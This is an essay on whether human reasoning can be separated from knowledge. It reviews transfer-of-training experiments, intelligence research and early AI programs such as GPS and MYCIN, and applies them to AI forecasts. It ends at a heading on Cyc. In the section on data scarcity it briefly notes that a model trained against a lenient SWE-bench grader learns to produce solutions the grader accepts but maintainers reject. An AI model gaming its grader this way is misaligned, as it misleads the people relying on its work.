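# Is human reasoning separable from knowledge? The evidence since 1901 and what it means for forecasting AI

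## What separating reasoning from knowledge would mean

Psychologists have asked since the start of the twentieth century whether people can reason well about things they know little about. In this debate, knowledge means the facts, concepts, patterns and procedures of a field that a person has stored in memory. Reasoning means working out, in steps, a conclusion or plan that the person has not already stored. A doctor can recognise measles at a glance from knowledge. When a patient's symptoms match nothing familiar, the doctor has to reason from physiology about what could cause them all, but the physiology is itself knowledge. Most reasoning outside puzzles draws on stored knowledge in this way, and nobody can tell from a good conclusion alone how much of it came from knowledge and how much from reasoning.

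Artificial intelligence made this a practical question, because a computer can take in more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. Many forecasters assume that reading is not enough to reason as people do. They think people can reason far beyond what they know, while machines do well only where data are plentiful.

### The argument behind the forecasts

Set out in steps, the assumption leads to a prediction, and different research bears on each step.

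1. People do well in fields that are new to them. Studies of expert judgement bear on this, and so do experiments that set people a task they have never practised.
2. They do well there because they reason, and their reasoning works on any subject. This claim has the longest record. Experiments on whether training in one subject helps in another began in 1901, and later research on chess memory, on experts and novices, on courses in thinking and on early AI programs tests the same point.
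3. Machines do well where data are plentiful, and because of the data. Tests of what language models carry from one field to another bear on this.
4. So machines will lag behind people where data are scarce. Past forecasts offer a check here, as does alignment research, the work on making AI systems do what people intend and on checking that they do.

The prediction compares machines with people, so it can fail if machines do better in such fields than forecasters expect or if people do worse.

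Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company SSI, argued in November 2025 that people may simply learn better than AI models. He was speaking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Hundreds of millions of years of evolution may have equipped people to see and walk well, he said, but mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have done the same. Since people learn those reliably too, they "might have just better machine learning, period". He said models generalise far worse, meaning that they cope less well with cases unlike the ones they trained on. His claim is about learning rather than current skill, and Patel remarked in the same conversation that models already beat the average person at language, mathematics and code.

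This is different from claiming that people succeed by reasoning. Someone who learns quickly may do well in a new field because they soon have the knowledge. Sutskever himself described a human being as lacking a huge amount of knowledge and relying on continual learning instead. Learning quickly is an advantage, but it still requires something to learn from.

*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research group Forethought, makes the matching claim about machines. It holds that present AI needs far more data than a person to learn a skill and is worse at applying what it learns to new situations, and that both problems make it weak "in domains where there is little data". It also separates a trained network from the procedure that trained it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, yet one learning procedure, AlphaZero, can master either game. Similarly,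 physicists do not easily become doctors, although the same human capacity to learn produces both. So even a clear statement of the forecast accepts that human expertise transfers poorly between fields, and attributes the human advantage to the ability to learn.

### How a language model learns

A language model starts as a large network of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, engineers feed it trillions of tokens (words or word fragments), have it predict each next token, and adjust the parameters to make the actual next token more likely. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model takes perhaps thousands of steps towards solving a problem, a grader scores the solution, and the score becomes the training signal for every step. In the plain version that Sutskever described, the model learns nothing until it has produced something to grade. The method therefore suits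 verifiable tasks, whose results someone can check easily and reliably, such as formal proofs or code that must pass tests. Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes the process as manufacturing data, in which engineers use computing power to generate attempts until some pass the check, then train the model to produce more like them. This works only if the model already has some chance of reaching a right answer, so companies pay experts for worked examples of each skill.

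The essay also gives the usual measure of the human advantage, sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A person who hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour encounters about 200 million by adulthood, whereas the strongest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. That is 100,000 times as many at 20 trillion tokens and a million times as many at 200 trillion.

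One objection to the ratio is that evolution did the human pre-training. Patel answers that the genome, at about three gigabytes, is too small to hold anything like a model's parameters, though he allows that evolution may have found good settings for learning. Another objection is that people also take in sights and sounds, which would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Patel replies that blind and deaf people grow up just as intelligent without much of that input. Both answers seem reasonable, but the ratio has a different flaw. Sample efficiency compares learners at the same level of skill, and an eighteen-year-old has not reached the level of a model that has read most of medicine and law. Patel's stronger point is about learning an additional skill. An educated person does not need a hundred professors to pick up one more programming language.

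A fairer test gives people and models the same new material. McClelland and co-workers at Stanford did this and found that people learned and generalised robustly, while models further trained on the material largely failed to generalise. Models given the material in the prompt matched the weaker group of people, who had not worked out an efficient way to represent the problem. The gap thus depends on how the model receives new information, so a forecast about fields with little data has to specify whether models will learn from further training or from the prompt.

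### A chess master takes up bridge

"Separable" can mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse in arguments about AI. The example of a chess master who takes up bridge helps distinguish them. Emanuel Lasker, world chess champion for 27 years, wrote extensively on bridge in the 1920s, and the next two champions, Capablanca and Alekhine, also played it.

Reasoning and knowledge are **distinct** if someone can measure one, or an injury can damage one, separately from the other. On the first evening, our master would do well on a test of unfamiliar puzzles and badly on a quiz about bidding. Psychologists call skill at solving unfamiliar problems fluid ability, and skill that rests on acquired knowledge crystallized ability. Some medical evidence supports this split. Patients with semantic dementia gradually lose their knowledge of what things are, and *Divergent effects of healthy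 ageing on semantic knowledge and control* cites several studies in which brain damage impaired either that knowledge or the system that controls its use, independently of the other. However, controlling the use of knowledge is only part of reasoning. The frontal lobes matter for fluid ability, according to *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence*, and *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* reports that patients with frontal damage scored 0.46 standard deviations below healthy people on a fluid test. They scored 1.30 below on a test of producing words quickly, so the damage did not affect fluid ability alone.

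The same problem arises with language models, which may fail because they lack a fact or because they reason badly from a fact they have. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) finds both kinds of failure but cautions that this does not imply a strict separation between knowledge and reasoning.

Reasoning is **portable** if training it in one field helps in another. If the master's reasoning is portable, years of chess should reduce the time he needs to become good at bridge. Psychologists use the word transfer for the effect of learning one thing on performance at another. Transfer is near when the two tasks are similar and far when they are not. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) gives school examples. Analytic geometry should help with calculus because the two overlap, but there is no good reason to expect Latin sentence structure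 to help. In *No “far transfer”*, Fradera (2017) says that learning to ride a BMX helps with a racing bike, and asks whether it would also help with a motorbike, a unicycle or a helicopter.

Writers define "far" transfer differently. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) describes transfer between two very similar school tasks as near, and transfer from school subjects to life outside school as far. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) lists nine dimensions along which two situations can differ, and argues that it is misguided to give a single figure for far transfer.

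Sala and colleagues pooled many earlier meta-analyses of memory exercises, video games, music and chess lessons. The memory training did improve performance on other memory tasks. For far transfer, meaning gains on tasks unlike the training, the average effect was zero after they corrected for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results. *Toward a Science of Effective Cognitive Training* describes far transfer as still hotly debated. The programmes were also training courses, very different from a chess master's decades of play, so the result is better evidence about brain-training products than about Lasker.

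Sala and colleagues attribute excellence in several fields to general ability, which is whatever makes people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. On their account, people with more of it learn each field faster, but learning one field doesn't improve performance in the next. So if a chess master becomes a fine bridge player within a year, chess may have helped, or the same general ability may have made both games easy. To tell which, a researcher would need to compare the master with someone equally able who had never played chess.

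Reasoning is **sufficient** if it makes up for missing knowledge. In that case, a chess master who knows little more than the rules of bridge would beat experienced club players who calculate less well. Most of the anecdotes that the chess historian Edward Winter collects in *Chess and Bridge* suggest otherwise. Gerald Abrahams, who wrote books on both games, had heard that Lasker "mastered every move of bridge without being a successful performer", though he saw Capablanca play very well, if woodenly. Harry Golombek, who often partnered or opposed Alekhine at bridge in 1939, thought him very weak and contradicted a biographer who had called him excellent. But Winter also prints a letter naming Tobias Stone, a promising New York chess player of the 1930s who gave up chess and became a world-class bridge player, and a Soviet challenger for the women's world chess title later won several world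 championships at bridge. Neither success shows that reasoning was sufficient, because both players had years to learn the game. According to the same letter, most people who judge chess masters' bridge are unqualified to do so.

Evidence for one of these properties is not evidence for the others. If an injury ruined the master's puzzle-solving but left their memory of every bridge convention intact, that would be good evidence that reasoning and knowledge are distinct, but it would not show whether chess helps at bridge. If chess training did cut the time needed to learn bridge by a fifth, the master might still lose for years. Even if it gave no help, a very able beginner might still out-reason the club players, since general ability could be strong without being trainable. The failure of far transfer in experiments therefore weakens the case for teaching chess as mental exercise, but it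 does not by itself refute the forecasters. Their argument requires reasoning to be sufficient, at least enough to make up for knowledge that a field with little data cannot provide.

### What it means for data to be scarce

"Little data" also covers several situations. In some fields there are few examples to learn from. Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, gives the example of negotiating with an armed movement such as the Houthis. There is plenty of commentary on such talks, but almost nobody has recorded, move by move, how to conduct them. Reed compares training on the commentary to training a chess program on articles about chess instead of on games.

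In other cases the problem is feedback, the information that tells a learner whether a judgement was right. A chess player who loses a piece by mistake knows it at once. Reed contrasts this with the board game Twilight Imperium, which he rarely plays because a game takes about twelve hours. He prepares for weeks, and his plans usually stop fitting the game within minutes. Feedback can also be quick but misleading. Reed says that on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks drawn from real software projects, the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. A model trained against such a grader learns to write solutions that the grader accepts, even if the maintainers would reject them.

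Philosophy is the clearest case of a field with no agreed right answers. More examples do not help much there, because people disagree about which ones are good. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people have a better record of evaluating ordinary science than philosophy or futurism, and that the more conceptual parts of alignment research will therefore be harder to check.

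Forethought sorts data shortages into three kinds: a training set may need more data of a kind it already has, better data for the same skills, or any data at all on a skill it does not cover. This helps an AI company decide what to buy. For comparing machines with people, it matters more whether examples, feedback or agreed answers are lacking, because a fast learner's advantage differs among these cases. When examples are few, someone who learns a lot from each has a clear advantage. When feedback is missing or wrong, that person may simply become confident sooner. In a field without agreed answers, it is hard even to say what being ahead would mean.

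### If the answer is no

Suppose the evidence shows that people do not reason well far beyond what they know. Forecasters who predict that machines will be slow to match people at negotiation or long-range strategy assume that people are good at these things. But if human skill in these areas also depends on practice and feedback, and people get little of either, they may be less skilled than those forecasters assume, and a machine could match them without being very good.

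The other consequence is that people and machines may need the same missing knowledge. Reed argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that for most tasks the records a model would learn from do not exist. He adds that greater sample efficiency does not help when there are no relevant data. If so, a brilliant newcomer and a powerful model need the same trials and records, and producing them would help both.

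These consequences push forecasts in different directions. A low human standard brings forward the date at which machines match people, while a shared need for knowledge delays the date at which either becomes reliable in the field. A forecast that gives only the date of "human level" leaves out the second date. Even if human reasoning is not separable from knowledge, machines might still not catch up. A machine that needs a thousand times as many examples as a person will trail people in a field that has only fifty, even if everything people can do there comes from knowledge.

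## 1901 to 1963: training stays narrow while ability is general

Nineteenth-century educators believed that reasoning learned in one subject carries over to others. They taught Latin and geometry to pupils who would never need either, on the theory that hard study strengthens the whole mind as exercise strengthens a muscle. Psychologists call this belief formal discipline. R. N. Roark, who wrote a handbook for teachers, held that training any one faculty of the mind indirectly improves the rest. Another handbook claimed that people with a grounding in mathematics would be better at finding the shortest way to any goal in everyday life. Hardly anyone had tested these predictions. One exception was William James, who reported in 1890 that weeks of memorising *Paradise Lost* had not helped him learn French poetry any faster.

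### Guessing areas, weights and lengths

Edward Thorndike of Teachers College in New York and Robert Woodworth of New York University checked the belief by experiment. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), they tested people on one skill, trained them on another until they improved, and then tested the first skill again.

In the main example, six people estimated the areas of paper shapes in square centimetres, with three sample squares for reference. The shapes included rectangles, triangles, circles and irregular figures. Each person then trained by making one to two thousand guesses at the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres, and saw the true area after each guess. Then they took the first test again, without feedback. The table gives each person's average error after training as a percentage of their error before, so a figure above 100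 means the person got worse.

| Person | Training rectangles, with feedback | Similar rectangles, no feedback | Other shapes of similar size, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| T. | 31 | 67 | 70 |
| Be. | 45 | 29 | 19 |
| Br. | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| J. W. | 77 | 111 | 175 |
| W. | 83 | 26 | 118 |
| E. B. | 8 | 42 | 75 |

The first column understates the effect of training, because the baseline averages the first hundred guesses and people improved fastest in the first few. Four of the six also got better at the other shapes, so some of the training carried over, but two got worse. Everyone except Be. improved less on the other shapes than on the rectangles. By the end, average errors were between 0.4 and 4 square centimetres on the training rectangles, compared with 5 to 21 on the other shapes.

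The effect of practice usually weakened as the test material became less like the training material. Thorndike and Woodworth had two people practise judging weights of 40 to 120 grams and then estimate the weights of everyday objects. For objects in the same range, such as a cup and a pack of cards, one person's average error fell from 47 grams to 18 and the other's from 23 to 20. For heavier objects, such as books and a shoe, the first person's error still fell, from 120 grams to 80, while the second's stayed at about 94.

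A simple piece of knowledge sometimes carried over best. A subject called N., who knew only that an inch is 2.54 centimetres, misjudged the areas of four small shapes by 22.7 square centimetres on average. After she looked at areas of 1, 10, 50 and 100 square centimetres for two minutes, her average error fell to 8.8. Twenty-eight rounds of practice on rectangles then reduced it only to 6.0.

In another set of experiments, closer to schoolwork, Thorndike and Woodworth had people practise finding particular kinds of words on a printed page and tested them on other kinds. One man spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs and cut his time from 617 seconds to 431. His time on other parts of speech fell from 42 minutes 36 seconds to 40 minutes 55, and his errors on them rose from 15 to 50. Eight people who had no training were 5 to 14 per cent faster on the second test, so even the small gains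 in speed on other kinds of words may come partly from taking the test twice.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that the mind is "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations", and that practice spreads only where two skills share identical elements. Thorndike later gave the example that learning addition helps with multiplication because multiplying includes adding. In the area experiment, a subject called Be. had noticed a constant error in the training guesses and corrected for it in both tests, so that habit was an element the two tasks shared.

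These experiments do not settle whether reasoning transfers from one field to another. They had few participants and trained perception rather than reasoning. They also tested people on the second task right after training, and Thorndike and Woodworth acknowledged that training might instead help people improve faster at it later.

### Teaching the principle

Charles Judd, another American psychologist, objected that people carry over general principles, which a list of shared elements could miss. In an experiment he reported in 1908, fifth- and sixth-grade boys threw darts at a target under twelve inches of water. Light bends as it leaves the water, so the target is not where it appears to be. One group first learned the theory of refraction, which explains this. At twelve inches the two groups did about equally well, since everyone had to learn to handle the dart. When Judd reduced the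 water to four inches, the boys who knew the theory adjusted quickly and the others kept making large errors. Judd did not report the number of boys or their scores.

In 1941 Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder ran a similar experiment with ninety eighth-grade boys, using an air gun because darts kept bouncing off the water. They counted the shots each boy needed before he could hit the target reliably. Boys given no explanation needed an average of 9.1 shots with the target six inches deep, then 6.0 at two inches. Boys who had read about refraction, including a sentence on the effect of depth, needed 7.7 and 4.6. The differences were modest, and only the one at two inches was fairly unlikely to be due to chance. Every group needed about three fewer shots on the second task than on the first, so the explanation helped on both tasks but did not increase transfer between them.

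Judd's result is compatible with identical elements if a principle can be an element, and Thorndike had counted general principles among them. But a principle is also knowledge. Knowing about refraction helps people hit targets at any depth and spear fish, because the same fact about light applies, but it doesn't help them choose a bridge bid. The experiment is therefore good evidence for teaching principles along with practice, but little evidence about reasoning that works on any subject.

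In the 1930s, M. C. Barlow tried to train reasoning itself. He gave seventh- and eighth-graders twelve twenty-minute lessons in analogy, analysis and generalisation, and tested them on writing the morals of Aesop's fables. Their average score out of fifteen rose from 3.3 to 5.4, while a matched group without the lessons stayed at about 3.1. The effect was large, although drawing a general lesson from a story is close to what the lessons taught. When Barlow retested some of both groups a year later, the pupils who had taken the lessons averaged 5.7 and the others 5.8. The untaught pupils had caught up by growing older and going to school. Later attempts to teach thinking, from the 1980s onwards, faced the same problem.

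### Thorndike counts the school subjects

In 1924 Thorndike returned to the question of whether some school subjects improve intelligence more than others. He gave more than 8,500 high-school pupils an intelligence test at the beginning and end of a year, and compared pupils whose courses were alike except for one subject. A second study added about 5,000 pupils. On average across the two studies, a year of algebra, geometry or trigonometry added about 3 points, and arithmetic with bookkeeping added 2.6. Latin or French added 0.8, the same as physical training. Pupils' ability at the start mattered far more than any subject, and those who began with the highest scores gained the most.

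Thorndike used this to explain why Latin had seemed to improve thinking. Able pupils used to take Greek and Latin, so people thought those subjects made good thinkers. When the able pupils moved to physics and trigonometry, people credited those subjects instead. He argued that if they all took dramatic art, it would seem to make good thinkers too.

### Why unrelated scores go together

Thorndike's explanation requires some pupils to be more able in general, which is hard to reconcile with a mind made of separate skills. The English psychologist Charles Spearman published evidence for general ability in a 1904 paper on "general intelligence". He tested how well schoolchildren could tell apart musical pitches, shades of grey and weights, and compared the results with their standing in school subjects. He chose these tests because he thought they involved the simplest mental acts that were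 still intellectual.

Spearman measured how closely two sets of scores were related using their correlation, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. At a preparatory school for boys, the correlation was 0.83 between Classics and French, 0.70 between Classics and mathematics, and 0.66 between Classics and telling pitches apart. He explained these correlations by a single general factor, which psychologists now call *g*, plus a factor specific to each test. He treated practice as a disturbance to remove, and calculated that including trained musicians in a test of pitch could shift a true correlation of 0.50 by about 0.14.

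Thorndike and Woodworth had cited evidence against general ability from Clark Wissler, who found hardly any correlation among the mental tests given to students at Columbia. But those students were a narrow, able group and the tests were short and therefore unreliable, both of which push correlations towards zero.

Both findings can be true. In an invented class of four pupils, each pupil's score in a subject is their general ability plus or minus a few points specific to that subject. A term of Latin then raises everyone's Latin score by 15 points and leaves their geometry scores unchanged.

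| Pupil | General ability | Latin before | Latin after | Geometry before | Geometry after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40 | 42 | 57 | 39 | 39 |
| Ben | 50 | 47 | 62 | 52 | 52 |
| Clara | 60 | 61 | 76 | 58 | 58 |
| David | 70 | 70 | 85 | 71 | 71 |

The correlation between Latin and geometry scores is 0.96 both before and after the course. Spearman would find that ability is general because he compared pupils with one another, while Thorndike would find that training is narrow because he compared each pupil with their earlier self.

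Suppose that only Clara and David in the same table had chosen Latin. They would average 64.5 in geometry and the others 45.5, so a headmaster might credit Latin with a gain of 19 points when it had added none. Speed of learning can mislead in the same way. If each week of geometry lessons raises a pupil's score by a tenth of their general ability, Clara and David will gain 6.5 points a week on average, against 4.5 for Anna and Ben. Similarly, a chess master who picks up bridge quickly may be drawing on general ability rather than on chess training. Thorndike and Woodworth warned in 1901 that a correlation between two skills might come from inborn capacities. To rule this out, a researcher needs random assignment, or at least a measure of ability from before the first course began.

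Hauspie, Duyck and colleagues (2024) later applied this test to Latin in *Is studying latin associated with (Non–)linguistic cognitive transfer?*, a study of 1,731 secondary pupils. Pupils in their first year of Latin already had higher intelligence scores than their classmates. The gap was wider in the second year but smaller in the last, when lasting benefits from Latin should have made it larger. Only vocabulary showed a trend that looked like transfer. Each year group contained different pupils, though, so some of the change may reflect which pupils continued with Latin.

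A German study with better controls, Haag and Stern's *In Search of the Benefits of Learning Latin*, compared 208 pupils in Nuremberg, of whom 115 began with Latin and 93 with English. The groups did not differ in intelligence or school marks at the start, and after two years they still did not differ in intelligence or mathematics. After four years, pupils with four, two or no years of Latin were equally good at deductive and inductive reasoning. Those with the most Latin were better at finding grammar mistakes in German, which is much closer to what Latin lessons practise. But among fifty university students learning Spanish, those who had taken Latin at school made more grammar errors in a translation than those who had taken French, 5.9 on average compared with 4.0.

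Spearman's pupils had been studying Classics and French, so the correlations among their marks show that some pupils learn most subjects better than others. They cannot show that reasoning is sufficient without knowledge, for example that an able pupil could do well in French without having learned any.

Correlations also don't establish what general ability is. Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed in 1916 that the same pattern would appear if each test drew on a large sample of many small, independent abilities. Scores on two tests would then correlate because their samples overlapped. This is close to Thorndike's picture of the mind. General ability does predict performance across subjects, but it may not be a single faculty that a person could train.

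### Cattell divides general ability

Raymond Cattell, who had worked with Spearman in London, argued from the 1940s that Spearman's one factor was really two, fluid and crystallized ability. In 1963 he analysed the scores of seventh- and eighth-grade pupils and found two broad factors that correlated with each other. He expected the correlation because, in his account, people invest fluid ability in learning, so those who reason well tend to accumulate more knowledge if they get the schooling.

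Neither factor is a pure measure of reasoning or of knowledge. *Relationship of prefrontal brain lateralization to optimal cognitive function differs with age* combines tests of speed, working memory and reasoning into the fluid score, and tests of vocabulary and naming into the crystallized score. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* treats this broader use of "fluid" as the norm, but notes that some psychologists reserve the word for reasoning alone. Many tasks, such as listing as many animals as possible in a minute, need both abilities.

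Ageing gives the clearest reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as separate. In an early study described in *Cognition in Healthy Aging*, Jones and Conrad gave the US Army's tests from the First World War to 1,191 people aged 10 to 60. Age made little difference to scores on general information and on synonyms and antonyms, but a larger difference to scores on number series and verbal analogies. In more recent work, processing speed falls almost in a straight line from early adulthood while vocabulary grows until people are in their sixties, according to *Processing speed moderates the relationship between age and crystallized intelligence*. Comparing people of different ages at one time can mislead, because the older people often had less schooling, but two abilities that change in opposite directions are at least distinct.

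Fluid and crystallized ability are less independent than the average curves suggest. In 2022 Elliot Tucker-Drob and colleagues analysed two large studies that had followed the same adults for years. People who lost more fluid ability than others of their age also tended to gain less crystallized ability, or to lose some. This counts against the idea that older people make up for slower reasoning by adding knowledge, since those who most need the extra knowledge tend to gain the least. Other longitudinal work also finds that abilities partly decline together. In the results that *Disentangling the Effects of Processing Speed* summarises, a common factor accounts for 39 per cent of the variation in how much any one ability changes. That factor need not be a single cause. *Structure and Correlates of Cognitive Aging in a Narrow Age Cohort* points out that many separate causes could occur together,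 or that each could affect many abilities.

Brain damage separates reasoning from knowledge more sharply. In 1999 James Waltz and colleagues compared a few patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, with patients who had damage to the front of the temporal lobes, at the sides. The groups had similar overall IQ. The prefrontal patients could solve problems that needed only one relation, but did very badly when they had to combine two, such as when working out who is tallest from separate statements about pairs of people. The temporal patients reasoned normally, but did worse than the prefrontal patients on tests of memory and of knowledge about the world.

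Each group failed where the other did better, so the difference cannot be just that one kind of test was harder. Despite the small groups, this is strong evidence that reasoning and knowledge are distinct. It is not evidence that reasoning is sufficient without knowledge, because the problem about heights requires only an understanding of "taller than", which the temporal patients still had. A medical diagnosis would have required much more knowledge.

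In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled studies of more than 600,000 people and found that an extra year of education raised scores by roughly one to five IQ points. The gain appeared in every broad category of ability, including fluid tests. If general ability were fixed, schooling would add knowledge without raising fluid ability. Because able pupils stay in school longer, the meta-analysis included only studies with some protection against selection. Some adjusted for earlier test scores, while others used laws that had raised the school-leaving age or compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school.

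This is the best evidence from this line of research that schooling can help people with tasks they were not directly taught. It gives more support to the view that reasoning is portable than Thorndike's study did, because he compared school subjects with one another and could not measure the effect of school as a whole. However, higher scores on many tests may come from many separate improvements. In 2015 Ritchie and colleagues analysed the scores of Scots who took intelligence tests at 11 and again at about 70. Schooling appeared to have improved particular skills directly, as Thorndike would have expected, without raising the general factor that the tests share.

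## 1957 to 2017: programs that reason and programs that know

Studies of pupils could not separate reasoning from knowledge, because every pupil already knows a great deal. A computer program contains only what its programmers put in, so AI researchers could build programs with a general method and little knowledge, or with a simple method and much knowledge, and compare how well they performed.

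### A method without a subject

In 1957 Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS). Their earlier program, the Logic Theorist, had found proofs in symbolic logic using methods specific to logic. To design GPS, they asked students to think aloud while solving logic problems and looked for a strategy that would also work on other kinds of problems.

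The design, printed in Computers and Automation (1959), has two parts. The core contains general methods for dealing with objects, with operators that turn one object into another, and with differences between objects. A separate description specifies what these are in a particular subject. In chess, for example, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon called the program general because its methods were separate from the subject matter. They had deliberately separated reasoning from most knowledge, and were betting that the same reasoning would work across subjects.

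The main method is means-ends analysis. The program finds the most important difference between its current state and its goal, chooses an operator that reduces that difference, and repeats. If the operator cannot be used yet, making it usable becomes a new goal. In their example, a father wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car reduces, but the car needs a battery. A repair shop can supply one, and he needs a telephone to contact the shop.

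In one logic puzzle, GPS had to turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R", where the letters stand for any statements. The program had twelve rules for rewriting expressions, a ranking of six kinds of difference between them, and a table of which rules affect which differences.

| Expression | Difference from the target | Rule applied |
|---|---|---|
| R and (if not P then Q) | R is on the wrong side | Swap the two sides of "and" |
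| (if not P then Q) and R | The left part has "if … then" instead of "or" | Replace "if A then B" with "not A or B" |
| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swap the two sides of "or" |
| (Q or P) and R | None | Stop |

In the second row A is "not P", so "not A" is P. GPS had already tried another rule for that difference but rejected it because it would first have had to change "if … then" into "or". The whole solution took 16 goals and subgoals.

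The same core, given rules for algebra and trigonometry instead of logic, proved that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x equals 1, in 33 goals. A 1969 book by Newell and George Ernst reported that GPS had solved eleven kinds of problem. Its reasoning could be reused, at least on problems that people could describe in this form.

It was much less successful at making up for missing knowledge. If any of twelve rules could apply at each step, there would be 20,736 possible four-step sequences and 62 billion ten-step sequences. If means-ends analysis ruled out all but two rules at each step, there would be only 1,024 ten-step sequences, but about a thousand trillion fifty-step sequences. A good general method lets a program solve longer problems, but the number of possibilities still multiplies with every step.

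GPS could also plan by solving a simplified version of the problem and using that solution as a guide. Splitting a ten-step problem into two five-step ones would cut the number of possible sequences from 62 billion to about 500,000. But the simplified solution may not work on the real problem, and in the paper's example the first plan failed.

Knowledge of the subject cuts the search in a different way. A student of trigonometry learns to turn everything into sines and cosines, which removes most of the choices. GPS did roughly this in its proof, but clumsily. *Computers and Automation* records the view of GPS's builders that beyond a certain point the program would have to discover special methods for each subject, which it never learned to do on any scale. Programmers also had to decide which operators and which features of a situation mattered. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *In Pursuit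 of Mind*, describe that choice as a key insight in solving any problem, so people were doing some of the hardest thinking before GPS started.

### Four forecasts for 1967

Simon announced four forecasts at a banquet of operations researchers on 14 November 1957, and Simon and Newell (1958) published them in *Heuristic Problem Solving*. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

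Simon and Newell started from the premise that computers could now handle ill-structured problems, meaning those with vague goals or no known reliable procedure. They thought most important business decisions were of this kind, but admitted that there were very few working examples. Besides the Logic Theorist, these included a program that learned to tell the letters O and A apart, one that designed small electric motors, and one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers", according to the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Each worked on a narrow task that its programmers had already made well structured, so together they were weak evidence that computers could decide a company's strategy.

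The mathematician Richard Bellman, also at RAND, mocked the forecasts in *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958), writing that anyone who wants honour as a prophet should follow the "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport, Simon called the forecasts a highly successful exercise in futurology and said he would make them again for the same reasons.

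### Knowledge in place of search

Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, took the opposite approach at Stanford. From 1965 he worked with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and others on DENDRAL, a program that identified molecules. A mass spectrometer breaks a compound into fragments and records their masses, and a chemist then works out what structure could have produced them. Even a plain hydrocarbon with 20 carbon atoms has 366,319 possible structures. DENDRAL used chemists' rules about how molecules break to exclude most candidates, predicted the fragments each remaining candidate would produce, and ranked those candidates by how well the predictions matched the data.

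In *On Generality and Problem Solving* (1971), Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg distinguished how many kinds of problem a program can attempt from how good its answers are. They argued that generality rarely goes with superior performance: "The experts usually are specialists." According to Feigenbaum's note in Stanford's catalogue, this was the first paper to publish the generalisation that knowledge is power.

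The two camps had more in common than their slogans suggest. In 1967 Newell lectured at Stanford on production systems, sets of if-then rules that apply whenever their conditions hold. He and Simon had developed them after becoming frustrated with GPS. Laird and Rosenbloom report that Feigenbaum and Buchanan got the idea of writing DENDRAL's chemistry as such rules from those lectures. DENDRAL still searched, but it used its knowledge of chemistry to choose where.

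Edward Shortliffe's MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s, used about 500 if-then rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. Under one rule, if an organism is round, stains a certain way and grows in chains, it is probably a streptococcus, with a certainty of 0.7. MYCIN worked backwards from the question of which organisms to treat, prompting the physician for whatever facts its rules required.

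In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published a test of the program MYCIN on ten cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on Stanford's faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed a treatment for every case, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside experts judged all the prescriptions without knowing which came from a computer. The score is the number of times, out of 80, that an expert judged a treatment acceptable.

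| Prescriber | Acceptable, out of 80 | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 65 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 | 62.5 |
| Specialist 2 | 48 | 60 |
| Research fellow | 48 | 60 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 | 57.5 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 57.5 |
| Specialist 4 | 44 | 55 |
| Resident | 36 | 45 |
| Specialist 5 | 34 | 42.5 |
| Student | 24 | 30 |

MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was two judgements, which is far too small to show that it was better. The experts also rejected more than a third of even MYCIN's prescriptions, so they can't have agreed closely on the right answers. The student's result is more informative, because a Stanford medical student is a very able reasoner but scored less than half as much as a program that reasoned only by chaining simple rules. In this narrow field, limited knowledge was a far greater handicap than limited reasoning.

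MYCIN's researchers later removed its medical rules and called what was left EMYCIN, for "empty MYCIN". It could not diagnose anything on its own, but when others added rules about lung function, it became a useful program for interpreting breathing tests. Its reasoning, like that of GPS, could be used in other fields, but experts had to supply the knowledge for each one.

Companies soon adopted programs of this type, which were called expert systems. John McDermott's R1 configured computer systems for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was among the first AI programs in daily commercial use. MYCIN never entered routine practice. By 1986 Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik had warned in *Expert Systems* of "unrealistic expectations" about the whole approach. The systems were brittle, meaning they failed badly just outside their subject. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat joked that a medical program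 given the details of a rusty old car might diagnose measles.

### Cyc and the cost of common sense

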